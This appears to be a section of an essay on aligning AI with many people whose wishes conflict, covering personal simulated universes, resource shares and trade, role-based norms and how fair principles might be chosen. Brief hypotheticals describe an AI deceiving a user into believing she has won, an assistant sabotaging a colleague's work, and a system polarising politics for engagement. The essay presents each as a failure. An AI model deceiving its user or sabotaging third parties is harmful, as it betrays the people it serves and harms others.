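If people's wishes conflict because they share a world, giving each person a separate one might remove the conflict. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) divides the problem of aligning an AI with many people into three tasks: learning each person's values, merging them, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that someone will solve the first task and proposes to skip the second by giving each person a simulated universe that an AI continually adjusts to suit that person alone.

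People could live in these universes as software, or keep their bodies and experience the simulation while robots looked after them. Nobody inside would be able to tell the simulation from reality. A user could be a king, a slave or a villain, and could undo choices he regretted. The other inhabitants could lack consciousness, like computer-controlled characters in a video game. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of such simulations.

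This would end most ordinary competition for goods. Ana and Ben could both have the flat by the river, because each would have their own river. Neither would have to compromise, even on small details, and nobody would have to compare their gains.

Some shared decisions would remain, because the simulations must run on real computers. Yampolskiy acknowledges that some AI would have to allocate resources between universes and protect each universe from interference by other users. He also suggests that copies of a person from different stages of life could each have a universe. If Ana makes nine copies of herself and everyone gets an equal share, she and her copies together have ten times as much as Ben. Preventing this would require a rule about who counts as a separate person, and Ana and Ben may disagree about that.

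Yudkowsky had considered giving each individual what they want, but rejected it as a starting point for a similar reason. The programmers would have to permanently decide what counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other. An infant given only what it wants might never grow up, because a six-month-old doesn't want to become an adult. He thought a collective system could later decide to give everyone a separate domain, but that no decision could be made in the other direction, and he called this a one-way hatch. The argument doesn't rule out ending up with separate domains, but people would need to make at least one decision together first.

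### Equal shares and trade

A less drastic suggestion is to keep everyone in the real universe but divide its resources into equal shares, which people can use or trade as they like. Someone who wants a quiet life on Earth needs very little from distant galaxies, so she could sell most of her share to someone who wants to fill them with happy people, and both would be better off.

Trade can even help with some conflicts over things that people can't divide. Suppose sixty people would each give up to 1 per cent of their share to have the dam, and forty would each give up to 2 per cent to keep the valley wild. Together the sixty would give up to 0.6 of a share and the forty up to 0.8, so the forty can outbid them, and nobody has to compare the sixty's disappointment with the forty's relief.

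However, the price acts as an aggregation rule. It counts people's preferences by how much of their share they would give up, and it gives everyone the same weight only because they started with equal shares. Each of the forty would also prefer to let the other thirty-nine pay for the valley, so they might fail to raise the money even though they want the valley more.

Growing richer doesn't necessarily end such disputes. The commenter on the Arbital page accepts that there might be plenty for everyone who wants only a happy, normal life. But many people also care about the world as a whole, and acting on any such preference uses resources that someone else could have used differently. A person who wants as much of the universe as possible to contain happy people won't be satisfied with an equal share of it, however large.

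### Beating a rival who isn't there

Neither arrangement gives Ana and Ben what they want from each other. Ana can't outrank the real Ben from a universe he isn't in. With equal shares, she could get seniority from him only by offering something he wanted more.

An AI could give Ana the illusion that she has won. Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best for users to forget that they are living in a simulation, because believing that nothing around them is real might harm them. Ana could then spend her life ahead of a simulated Ben and feel successful, wrongly believing that she was ahead of the real one. The real Ben could live under the same illusion in his own simulation, ahead of a simulated Ana.

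This would leave their actual wishes unsatisfied, as would a pill that makes someone feel she is the best. Asking for consent beforehand helps a little. If Ana understands the offer and accepts it, she shows that feeling successful matters more to her than actually outranking Ben, so the conflict was milder than it looked. If she refuses, the AI can satisfy her only by deceiving her against her will. Once she forgets, she also can't reconsider, because she no longer knows there is anything to reconsider.

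The AI could instead give Ana simulated rivals who are conscious, but somebody still has to lose. In the original office, one of two people comes second. If Ana and Ben each get a universe with one conscious rival to beat, two of four people come second.

The designers might create rivals who enjoy losing. But Ana would probably not count this as winning, just as few chess players would be proud of beating someone who was trying to lose. Many people would also object to creating people to be someone's inferiors.

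Characters without consciousness would avoid these problems if they could be convincing enough. With CEV, Yudkowsky faced the related question of whether an AI can predict people accurately without its models becoming people. He hoped so, because we can imagine how our friends would behave without creating new people in our heads. But CEV needs only rough predictions, whereas Yampolskiy's characters must convince someone who lives with them for years, and nobody knows whether they could do that without consciousness.

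Ana and Ben could also choose to share a universe. Yampolskiy allows this if they find values that suit them both, provided each can leave, which he calls a "divorce" option. Suppose each of them gains 3 from the other's company, being ahead adds another 2, and being behind costs 4. Living apart is worth 0. Whoever is behind gets $3-4=-1$ and leaves, and the other then has neither a rival nor company. They could take turns being ahead, which gives each of them an average of

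$$\frac{(3+2)+(3-4)}{2}=2.$$

Both prefer this arrangement to living apart, so the right to leave gives them a reason to compromise. But they are now dividing rank between them, which is the kind of decision Yampolskiy wanted to avoid. The compromise also wouldn't work for someone who is happy only when he is permanently in charge.

Yampolskiy says personal universes are strictly better for everyone except those who want other people to have less suitable universes. That exception covers the man who wants his neighbour to fail. She would be safe from him, but he would get only a simulation of her failure. Ana and Ben are a less clear case, because each would be happy for the other to live well, as long as the other came second.

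Separate domains therefore help most with conflicts over rival goods such as flats, though not over originals that people value for their history. They protect people from others' malice without satisfying it. They don't resolve competition for rank, unless people will accept an illusion of rank or rivals that aren't conscious. They would satisfy someone who wants to walk in a wild valley, but not someone who wants the real valley left alone for its otters.

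### Following norms that suit a role

An AI doesn't have to give either colleague what they want from the other. Zhi-Xuan et al. think it should meet the standards of its job, as a good doctor or referee does. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and it can do that without comparing its passenger's hurry with a pedestrian's.

For a general assistant, they suggest looking at what makes a human assistant good. A good assistant knows that it may have misunderstood what its user wants. It doesn't pretend that a hard choice has a right answer, so it would help Ana think about whether a promotion is worth spending less time with her children, but leave the decision to her. It lets her values develop without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk her out of an angry act of revenge, and would refuse to carry it out.

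Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already use people's judgments in this way more than they realise. Developers usually ask annotators to pick the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. The annotators' answers are evidence about what a helpful reply is, and may not match what they would want for themselves.

They also doubt that anyone could or would build one AI to maximise the satisfaction of everybody's preferences. It would have to learn billions of people's wishes and plan the whole economy around them, and companies and governments have little incentive to build something so impartial. It would also give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Many AI systems that each follow a limited set of norms would be easier to build and to check.

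In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) explain why satisfying each user isn't enough. They call an AI directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. In one of their examples, a system keeps people engaged on a social network by polarising politics, which is what its operator wants but harms society. Likewise, an assistant that sabotages Ana's presentation to get Ben promoted is directly aligned with Ben.

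In theory, a socially aligned AI would rank all outcomes by how good they are for society. Korinek and Balwit consider this unattainable in practice and propose a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. For instance, giving both colleagues a bonus could rank above giving neither one, while "Ana ahead" and "Ben ahead" remain unranked. Society would then give AI systems these more limited instructions and rely on laws, markets and social norms to deal with the effects on other people.

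A partial ordering avoids false precision, but the AI still needs some way to act when it can't rank its options. Suppose Ana is ahead of Ben and both colleagues get bonuses. The AI could put Ben ahead and cancel the bonuses, because its ordering ranks that as neither better nor worse. It could then put Ana back ahead, still without bonuses, because its ordering doesn't rank that against having Ben ahead either. Both are now worse off than at the start, although the AI never moved to an outcome that ranked below the one before. It can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing to end with anything worse than one of them, but this rule doesn't tell it whom to put ahead.

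### Who chooses the norms?

Norms can govern how Ana and Ben compete without deciding who should win. Both can accept that their assistants won't sabotage each other's work, and that the company will use an AI to judge their performance by published standards. One of them will still come second, but under rules they both accepted in advance, and without anyone having to compare how much each of them cares about rank.

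This works only if they agree on the standards. Suppose Ana scores 9 out of 10 for sales and 5 for training junior staff, while Ben scores 6 and 9. If the company weights both skills equally, Ben wins by 7.5 to 7. If sales count for 60 per cent, Ana wins by 7.4 to 7.2. Once they know their scores, each has a strong reason to argue for giving more weight to their own better skill. Their dispute about the standards is then as strictly competitive as their dispute about rank.

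Ana and Ben might agree more easily before they knew their scores. Arbital makes a similar point in defence of CEV. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree to let an AI work it out from the evidence, especially if it hasn't yet announced the answer. But the physicists are trying to discover the same fact, and there may be no fact about how much sales should count compared with training. Asking Ana and Ben to decide early therefore makes them more impartial, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

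Gabriel argues more generally that we should look for principles that people with different values could accept as fair, and he describes several ways to find them. He considers this the main task, rather than finding the true moral theory and building it into machines, because people would still disagree about that theory even if somebody had found it.

One way to avoid aggregating preferences is to look for principles that people already share, though perhaps for different reasons. Some people may support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and others because rights prevent suffering. But Gabriel notes that rights not to be harmed, which have wide support, give an AI no guidance when nobody is at risk of harm. Rights to goods such as health care would give it more guidance, but fewer people accept them.

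Agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on five principles, including fairness, privacy and transparency. But the documents differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Similarly, Ana and Ben could both sign a document that says promotions must be fair and still disagree about what fairness requires.

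Gabriel also considers asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. He thinks they would want AI to be safe, would rule out actions that benefit nobody, and might oppose large gaps between the winners and losers from AI. This is a good way to set aside self-interest, but it doesn't produce a single rule for who should get what, because Harsanyi and Rawls imagined much the same ignorance and disagreed about what people would choose.

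If people still disagree, they can discuss the principles and vote, but voting aggregates their preferences about which principles to adopt. Gabriel thinks this process could give the result a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument can't. But he admits that the paradoxes of social choice might return, because people could also disagree about who votes and how to count the votes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give three replies to the worry that people won't agree. First, an AI can follow norms that people would agree to if they negotiated, which spares them most of the negotiation. Second, if a system hardly affects anyone else, people with different values can use different systems. Third, people are more likely to agree on a few norms than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

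The first reply depends on the baseline that the imaginary negotiators start from, and somebody has to choose it. The second is convincing for many uses, such as choosing the style of an essay, but it doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, because each one's success affects the other. The third seems right as a comparison, since Ana and Ben could quickly agree not to sabotage each other but might argue for years about whose ambition matters more. Even with that agreement, the company would still have to decide how much sales should count.

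Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject every form of aggregation either. For judgments about whether an AI's words are harmful, they suggest giving more influence to the people the words would hurt most, or even following whoever objects most strongly. They also imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, and suggest that copyright holders might have a veto no matter how many users want it. Someone who thinks copyright law is too strict will object to the veto, and the argument will then be about whether the law is fair.

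Aggregating preferences about rules has some advantages over aggregating preferences about each outcome. People settle the rule only once, they can discuss it openly, and they often can't predict whether it will help or hurt them. These advantages shrink when the same people expect to lose every time. If Ben will always be better at training than at sales, he will oppose a rule that favours sales however early the company asks him.

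Role-based norms deal best with malice, because an assistant can refuse to harm Ana without finding out why Ben wants it to. They don't stop him from wanting it, or from being unkind in ways that no rule forbids. They can settle who gets a scarce flat if the applicants accept a queue or a lottery, though most applicants will still go without. They can make competition for rank fairer but can't let both colleagues win. They help least with the valley, because the professional norms that engineers follow in running a dam don't determine whether anyone should build it.
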